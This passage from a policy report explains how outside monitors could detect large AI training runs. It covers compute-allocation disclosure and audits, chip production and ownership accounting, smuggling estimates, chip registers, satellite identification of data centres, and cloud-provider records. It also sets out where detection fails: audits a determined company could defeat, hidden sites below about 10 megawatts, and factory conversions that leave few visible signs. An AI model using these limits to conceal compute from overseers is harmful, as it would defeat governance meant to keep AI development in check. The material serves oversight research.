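3. **Weight it by chip.** An hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one, so the company converts all the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It also estimates how much capacity was idle, including spares and new racks not yet in use.
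4. **Audit it.** The auditor has to establish that the computing it can see matches the claimed split, and that the company isn't using other computing out of its view.
5. **Publish the shares.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company releases the split, its conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it labelled as non-capabilities work.

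Dean and Larsen would have the audit happen after publication. But they want the published report to list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, so at least some of the checking would have to happen before publication. They suggest first publishing the figures in the safety framework that California's law already requires, then moving them to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real penalties.

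Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the version of the proposal on the group's blog, includes two example splits. Neither is a measurement of any company.

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
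| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to 98% and 99%. The remaining 2% and 1% seem to be customer traffic that the company later uses for training, which would explain why the proposal also gives capabilities totals of 66% and 20%. The unpaced example is close to what Anthropic's filing shows for early 2026, although the filing's figures are in dollars and don't separate capabilities work from other internal use.

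Anthropic has also voluntarily published a little of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes sharing three measurements, including compute allocation, and says that outside evaluators working at the company will monitor such figures. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development computing went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). One week is too short for a baseline, but regular figures would give a monitor a record of the operator's compute allocation in consistent units.

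The published shares alone would not reveal a risky run. Experiments and final runs both count as capabilities work, so if a company stopped a hundred experiments and gave their chips to one large run, the shares would stay the same. An auditor with access to the job log could see the change if the log was complete.

We can't be sure how complete it would be. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic procedure, but claim that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. Nobody has tested that figure in a working audit. If it means 6% of a company's total computing, the error for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 52 days. An audit that accurate might confirm that a company had cut capabilities work from 64% of its computing to 19%, but it could not rule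 out a single forbidden run.

Honest people can disagree about the labels. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it is safety research and the improvement is a side effect. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. Mislabelled capabilities work is among the problems that worry them most, because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

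The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a much narrower approach. It would identify the automated AI research activities likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to shift resources elsewhere only once a threshold is passed. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, including two of the institute's researchers, also opposes legal mandates to disclose general information about AI progress and would reserve mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents.

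The choice of definition could change the figures a great deal. Anthropic's 6% for safety includes interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. If some of that research also helped the company train better models, Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research, while the Institute for Progress might not restrict it. A monitor comparing two companies would need to know that both had used the same definition, and a monitor following one company over time would need the old figures recalculated whenever the definition changed.

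## Counting AI chips and tracing who buys them

If a company already has a building and enough power, a chip order is the earliest sign of a large training run that an outsider might see. Epoch AI estimates that factories make an AI chip's silicon about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it with its memory about 8 weeks before. The chips must then be installed. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its count of chip owners, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get new chips running in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. If a 90-day run follows, a monitor who learned of the order when manufacturing began would have eight to ten months before the run could finish. An order filled from stock gives less warning, and Nvidia held $21 billion of unsold or undelivered hardware at the end of 2025.

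### A narrow supply chain

TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. TSMC also dominates CoWoS, the packaging step that joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory.

The packaging plant is probably the best place to count AI chips. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor silicon. A monitor at TSMC's fabrication lines would have to pick out AI chips from a much larger flow of other products, while nearly everything that goes through CoWoS packaging ends up in an AI chip from one of those four companies.

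China is the main gap in counting AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. A Chinese manufacturer makes Huawei's chips, so a monitor would need China's cooperation to count them at the factory.

### Following a chip from factory to scrap

Every AI chip that leaves the factory must be in a warehouse, on its way to a buyer, installed or scrapped. In chip accounting, a monitor adds up the chips known to be in each of these categories and subtracts the sum from total production to find how many are unaccounted for. Epoch AI does a rough version of this from public information, and a regulator with legal powers could replace many of Epoch's estimates with records.

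1. Production comes first. A monitor inside the packaging plants could count finished units. Epoch AI has to divide each designer's revenue by an estimated average price, which works badly when a company is selling two generations of chip at once.
2. Next come sales. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of buyers, but it has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the buyers' capital spending. It also adds 3% to 6% to the largest buyers' chip counts because they pay lower prices.
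3. Delivery blurs the dates. Nvidia records a sale when it hands over the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. Some of the chips in Microsoft's column may still be on an assembler's floor.
4. Installation allows a cross-check, because running chips need power. Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's installed fleet at 781,000 H100-equivalents. When it instead multiplied CoreWeave's power capacity by the ratio of computing to power at another large site, it got 734,000, about 6% less.
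5. Resale and rental can put a chip in new hands without moving it. Chips can also go missing at this stage. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.
6. Retirement matters little at present. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that shipments from the last two years would make up most of the world's stock even if chips lasted for ever. A strict monitor would still want proof that an operator had destroyed a chip before striking it off the books.

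### Who owns the world's AI chips

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. They call the units chips, but these are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents and describes this as roughly a quarter of the world total. The number of physical chips is different, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s.

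The table combines several of Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The first row is 71% of 20.2 million, and the first three rows add up to the 15.7 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, counted as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
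| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

The five companies in the first row owned only 63% at the start of 2024, so ownership is becoming more concentrated. The count is also getting old. Epoch AI published the 71% figure before finalising its data for the first quarter of 2026, and the stock, which tripled in 2025, has probably grown a great deal since.

A monitor can know who owns AI chips without knowing who uses them or where they are. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so most of the chips OpenAI uses would appear in a list of owners under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the world's stock of AI chips to particular buildings.

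Most of the 3.36 million in the last row probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects and firms such as Tesla, not to hidden buyers. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Counting errors can also inflate this figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April the estimate for other owners included about a million H100-equivalents that belonged to Oracle and had been counted twice.

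Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

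Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, though mismatched customs figures alone can't prove it. It thinks most smuggled chips passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. If so, they would have been counted under "everyone else", the category with the weakest records.

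### From chips to FLOP

To judge whether a holding matters, the monitor has to convert chips into training compute:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a cluster of 10,000 H100s with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40% utilisation, does 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. At that rate, it reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

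A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. The 10^15 figure is rounded and applies to calculations with 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10^15. The same 10,000 chips can therefore look about twice as fast when their speed is given for 8-bit numbers.

| Assumption | FLOP per day | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
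|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 3.5 × 10^23 | 29 | 290 |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 6.8 × 10^23 | 15 | 146 |
| 8-bit, 100% utilisation | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 | 58 |

No real training run matches the last row, but it is the safe one to use for judging whether a cluster could have crossed a threshold. The first row is more useful for estimating when an ordinary run will finish.

Published estimates of training time differ because they are based on different chip speeds. Heim and colleagues' 90-day run on 60,000 H100s implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and the same utilisation, the run would take about 57 days, and the monitor would have about a month less warning.

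The formula also shows how accurate the accounts would have to be. One percent of the computing power listed under "everyone else" is 33,600 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of that size, running at the first row's speed, would reach 10^26 FLOP in 86 days. Even the 6% disagreement over CoreWeave's fleet amounts to 47,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the same run in about two months. Epoch AI's count is good enough to show which companies could attempt a very large run, but not to rule out that someone else is attempting one.

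### What an order reveals about its purpose

Fast links between chips point to training more clearly than any other detail. Executive Order 14110 used them in its reporting rule for clusters. According to Ansari, the rule covered clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. 100,000 H100s, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would reach the first threshold.

Fast links inside a rack are weaker evidence of a planned training run than they used to be, because Nvidia's B200 most commonly comes in racks of 72 chips that are already linked. The network between racks is more informative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast internal links but an outside connection too slow for distributed training. Such a group could still serve text to users, but a buyer who ordered hundreds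 of them without a faster network to join them would be poorly prepared for a large training run. Ordering that network doesn't prove that a buyer is planning such a run, since the buyer might only want to be able to switch between training and serving customers, as Anthropic does.

Having all the chips delivered to one address also makes a large training run easier. Delivery to several addresses is weaker evidence against such a run, since *Mechanisms* warns that several sites with as few as 5,000 chips each might one day train a model together.

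Delivery dates are ambiguous too. If 50,000 chips arrive in the same month, the buyer may have a run scheduled, or its data centre may just have been finished. CoreWeave installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to the data centres it needed for them. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave times its purchases to match data centre access because storing idle chips would tie up billions of dollars.

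A monitor's information about a chip order may be wrong or out of date. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for a site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Epoch AI calculated that this many chips should cost about $20 billion, and found that Oracle had not completed that phase of the site by April 2026. A monitor with the actual contract would know the true price and number of chips, but not what OpenAI meant to do with them.

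### The US government's warning signs

Chip sellers already have to look for suspicious buyers, though for a different reason. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, lists eleven warning signs of illegal diversion in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The table groups them by what the seller would notice.

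| Subject | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Buying history | The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or received some and then far more afterwards |
| Identity | The company has almost no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from its other versions; its address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list |
| Address | A home address for an order too big for personal use; an end user at a law office, virtual office or shipping company; an unknown installation site or headquarters; a purchaser in a country that needs an export licence |
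| Line of business | The named recipient, such as a freight forwarder or bank, has no evident use for so many chips |
| Data centre | The site does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips |
| Cloud service | The provider does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China |

The Bureau also advises sellers to check when a new customer was founded, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It recommends that sellers explain the licence rules, obtain a signed statement of the end use, and get written confirmation from the data centre, ideally backed by a visit or an independent auditor. It also advises them to examine data centres of 10 megawatts or more more closely, because these might be used to train models for companies in countries of concern.

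In its guidance on cloud training, the Bureau points to existing controls. A seller may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another listed country, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same can apply when chips already abroad get a new user or purpose, or when an American helps with the training. Sellers can't avoid the requirement by deliberately not finding out. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the guidance is not an official rule.

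The list has limits as a way of finding risky runs. The first two signs together match almost any customer that has grown quickly since 2022. CoreWeave, for example, had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022 and about 497,000 three years later. A well-known American developer preparing a forbidden run in its own data centre would probably match only the sign about rapid growth.

The data-centre sign is more useful, because a buyer with nowhere to run its chips may be planning to send them somewhere else. The 10-megawatt cutoff also suits smaller frontier runs reasonably well. CoreWeave's figures imply about 1,470 watts per installed H100, so 10 megawatts would supply roughly 6,800. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach the EU's threshold in about 43 days but need 14 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is longer than developers usually find worthwhile.

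### Registers and location checks

A seller's records show where a chip was meant to go when it was sold. Ansari concludes that export controls provide no way to verify who uses the chip afterwards, or for what. Most treaty proposals include a *chip register*, which would fill part of that gap by listing each chip, its owner and its location, and would be updated whenever any of these changed.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of an operator's chips for traces of forbidden training. The sample would be of little use if the operator owned chips it had never listed, so chip-producing countries would have to account for every chip from the start.

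Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict version in which the authorities would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. The authorities would normally refuse transfers out of the system and halt production at any factory they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today and would remain fairly effective if the compute threshold fell, because the authorities would track each chip individually. But they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may well be what prevents governments from agreeing to it.

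Someone also has to check that the chips are where the register lists them. *Mechanisms* describes how inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could begin this immediately if operators and host countries let the inspectors in.

Each chip could instead prove its location remotely. Servers in known places would send it a message and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area. This would require new chips or an added processor. Either would need better protection against tampering than current chips probably have, because anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake its location.

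Remote location checks suit export control, where the main question is often which country a chip is in. They would help less in spotting preparation for a risky training run, because a rough position cannot show whether a chip is alone or in a cluster of 60,000. The register would also have to record each chip's building and network.

If production kept growing as it has, a register that covered only new chips would include most of the stock within two years. But Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, and that these chips would set a lower limit on the size of run a monitor could reliably detect.

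## Watching data centres being built

Even if chips are missing from a register, running tens of thousands of them takes a building with its own substation and a lot of outdoor cooling equipment. Anyone can buy satellite images of such a building. An analyst can usually estimate the power available to its computers to within a factor of about 1.4 from those images, permits and company statements. Small sites are much harder to find, and even a large site looks much the same from outside whether its operator trains models there or serves customers.

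### Finding and identifying a site

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, and its researchers often read about a site before they find it in satellite images. After the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding sites without a tip.

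To identify a data centre, analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of diesel backup generators, and a substation. If a building is the right size but has only trucks and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which are enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count fans, an analyst has to buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

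Some sites lack the usual visible features. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors.

Permits can supply details that images don't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings, the owner, and the number and size of the generators. Some grid operators also report large new customers. But Cleanview, a firm that tracks planned US data centres, reports in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that there is no public list of them. Companies often operate under obscure names for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. In many other countries, permits may not be online at all.

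Company announcements need checking. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image taken 18 days earlier, which showed that the builders had not finished laying the foundations. The steel did not seem to be nearing completion until August.

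Images can also expose a breach of the rules. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but photographs taken from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones.

### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst can then estimate the number of chips from the cooling capacity, as the example of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows.

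1. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates that together they can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit document lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.
2. The analyst then works out the *IT power*, the power available to the computers themselves. Power supplies and lighting also produce heat, so the cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI assumes that a Google facility needs up to 1.2 times its IT power. That puts the building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts.
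3. Nobody can see the chips, so Epoch AI infers their type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of IT power and four types of Google chip, equal to 199,000 H100s. That is 840 per megawatt. If this building has the same mix, it holds between about 147,000 and 177,000 H100-equivalents.

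Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a building with a central estimate of 160,000 H100-equivalents, that gives a range of about 115,000 to 225,000, before counting any error about the chips. The error hardly matters to a monitor when the building is this large, because even 115,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^26 FLOP in 25 days, using the earlier assumptions of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation. It matters much more for a building that could only just reach a threshold.

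Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first calculated that a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin had a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because it had applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to air-cooled condensers.

Guessing the wrong chip can be just as bad. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use, partly because the number and type of chips are hard to work out from them. The figures in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* imply that 100 megawatts of IT power supports about 124,000 H100-equivalents at that Texas site, which uses recent Nvidia chips. Those in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* imply only about 48,000 for the same power at a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei chips. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter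 of the racks at Horinger are empty.

An estimate is much more reliable when it draws on several independent sources. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six, including the cooling equipment and direct reports of power capacity. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists judged that a new substation could supply about 150 megawatts because it was roughly the size of a neighbouring one. The city's utility had given the same figure for the extra power it expected to deliver.

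### How much of the world's computing is on the map

The figure Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026, that known sites hold 15% of the world's AI computing, is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% in September, across 86 sites, and Epoch AI put it at 46% on 3 December. The 90% interval runs from 30% to 79%.

Most of what Epoch AI's public map leaves out is probably not secret. Epoch AI generally omits data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest ones. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. A government with access to utility records could find many of these quickly. For now, the map is a good list of places where someone could carry out a very large run, but it can't rule out a run elsewhere.

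### Why hidden sites are the first problem to become unmanageable

The 10-megawatt limit on reliable detection, equal to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on a single analysis. Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. So the program's limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

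Still, detection should get harder at about this size, because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small rarely has a row of cooling towers. Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses. The last column of the table uses the same chip speed and utilisation as the Omaha example.

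| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Compute in a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

Electricity records have the same weakness, because other facilities can have loads like a data centre's. Data centres draw a high, flat load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to examine each one. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts. A data centre of about 0.1 megawatts also has a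 load similar to that of millions of other commercial customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips or the supervision of known sites, because those two tasks deal with chips the authorities already know about. The search for hidden sites depends on how a building looks from outside. If the compute needed for a risky run falls tenfold, investigators have to look for much smaller, less distinctive buildings among many more that look similar.

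Their argument is convincing, with one qualification they make themselves. If the authorities tracked every new chip perfectly, they would only have to search for hidden sites once, when an agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million of the chips already sold would remain unaccounted for after a serious effort to trace their owners, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise recommends relying mainly on tracking chips rather than on finding secret data centres.

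New chips do more computing per megawatt, so a site at the edge of reliable detection, around 10 megawatts, will be able to carry out larger training runs. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is slightly too slow to reach 10^26 FLOP within the practical limit of about nine months. Epoch AI projects that Omaha will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would power about 23,000, enough to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in around four months.

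### What a building reveals about its purpose

Some visible features help show whether a site is for AI and whether it is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI found that only two of the three zones had the heavy cooling typical of AI work. It took the coloured smears that spinning fans left in the images as a sign that a building had started operating, and it also looked for water vapour over the towers and cars parked outside.

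Thermal images could make data centres easier to monitor. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The mine consumes 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, which makes it as large as some of the biggest AI sites. A thermal image can show that such a site is busy, but not whether it is mining bitcoin or running AI, let alone whether the AI work is training or inference.

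Backup power is the best visible clue to whether a site is for training, but it is a weak one. Cleanview notes that training doesn't need the same guarantee of uninterrupted power as inference. A training run can resume from a saved copy after a failure, whereas users expect a chatbot to answer at any hour. A large site with few backup generators is therefore somewhat more likely to be for training. But its developer may have been short of money or time, and could add generators later. Cleanview also describes turbines that may power training at first and then become backup once the full grid connection is ready.

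A building with 100,000 H100-equivalents could support a very large training run, and several buildings close together could support a larger one if fast links joined them. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, but cautions that they may not be networked together. Satellite images don't settle whether the buildings are networked, and they don't show the network between racks.

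Two projects in Inner Mongolia show that information about a data centre's purpose usually comes from someone disclosing it. TechNode (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre there and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in the region, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, whose operator has said that it handles training-related requests. Neither statement binds the operator, and DeepSeek could switch to training without altering the building.

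A data centre's user can also change. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. xAI used Colossus 1 itself before Anthropic rented it. A monitor who inferred a training plan from the original owner's ambitions would have investigated the wrong company.

A finished cluster is evidence that its operator could carry out a training run that crosses a threshold, but very weak evidence that the operator intends to. A monitor still has good reason to ask for a declaration, and can calculate how soon a run there could cross the threshold.

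### How much warning construction gives

The table shows how long four projects took, or are expected to take, from the start of work to first use. The last column adds a 90-day training run starting at first use, to give the longest warning a monitor watching from the first day could have had.

| Site | Work began | First use | Time to first use | Time to end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 2024, inside a former factory | 2024 | 4 months | 7 months |
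| Abilene, first building | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 19 months |
| Horinger, first building | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months | 23 months |
| Ajman, first phase | October 2024 | December 2026 (planned) | 26 months | 29 months |

A reasonable estimate for a new site is a year and a half to two and a half years. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Abilene took 12 months from the first vertical construction to working buildings, the shortest time Cleanview had measured. Very large campuses take longer to complete. Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion, a campus of more than 1.5 gigawatts.

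But a developer doesn't have to wait for the whole campus to be finished before starting a training run. Abilene's eighth building probably opened in November 2026, 29 months after land clearing began. The first building alone held about 127,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as the 60,000-chip run described earlier would need. A monitor who used the campus's completion date to estimate when such a run could start would have been more than a year late.

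A monitor would also have less useful warning than the table suggests, because cleared land doesn't show what will be built on it. If no permit or announcement identifies the project, the monitor may have to wait for the roof or the cooling equipment. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, so a monitor who recognised the site from its roof would have about eight months before a 90-day run could end. At Abilene, an image from late June 2025 showed chillers in place at the first building, three months before it opened. A monitor who recognised the site only then would have had six months before such a run could end.

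Converting an existing building can avoid most of the construction that a monitor would look for. xAI says it turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into Colossus 1 in 122 days, after being told the job would take 24 months (BOND, *Trends in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The site needed no land clearing or new roof, so a monitor would have had to notice the power and cooling equipment being installed or the chips being delivered.

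## Recognising training from cloud records and chip telemetry

A cloud provider's records show much more of a customer's work than a satellite image can. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, such records would cover two of the developers most able to attempt a very large run. Simple arithmetic on the records can rule out many customers, but for the rest, the provider needs readings from the chips. An experiment from June 2026 suggests that a few basic readings can usually separate training from other work, at least on small groups of chips.

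### What the provider already records

Heim and colleagues held six interviews with cloud providers in 2023 and 2024 and read several providers' privacy policies. The table summarises their findings on each kind of record.

| Record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
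| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Does not apply |

Billing records are the best place to start because the provider sets up the machines itself, so a customer can't use 10,000 chips while appearing to rent 1,000. The network layout shows which servers can work together on one job. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can help show whether machines elsewhere are taking part in the job.

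There are two large gaps. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers and run all the software on them, so the provider has difficulty collecting readings from the chips, though it still controls the network. Developers that own their data centres have no independent provider. For those companies, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections and direct inspections by the regulator.

### Checking who the customer is

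Identity records are the easiest to fake. In 2024, websites were advertising AI-generated photographs of false identity documents. But few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider can investigate each of them thoroughly. Heim and colleagues point to the checks banks run on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report and finding out who ultimately owns the company.

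The law on reporting cloud customers' AI training is recent and mainly covers foreign customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal when its text was collected in March 2025.

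In November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a narrower rule, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting round chip export controls by renting the chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give customers from China or other listed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask whether the data centre has such customers, and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

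US export rules calculate this unit by multiplying a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need just over a year to reach even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than a frontier run needs. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the rule also counts the combined capacity of linked data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from then to obtain a licence.

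The rule's weakness for monitoring risky runs is that it depends on where the customer comes from. It does not cover an American developer that rents 60,000 chips for a forbidden run. The rule also may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and had pushed for a law to give it power over such rentals. According to the law firm Pillsbury, conditions on certain chip exports to China also cover the buyer's customer checks and the identity of remote users in several restricted countries.

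### Ruling customers out, then classifying the rest

Heim and colleagues propose a process that cloud providers could follow, based mostly on data that providers already hold.

1. **List the hardware that matters.** The provider works out which of its combinations of chips and networks could train a frontier model in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Providers tend to specialise, so the list may be short. Customers on any other hardware need no further attention.
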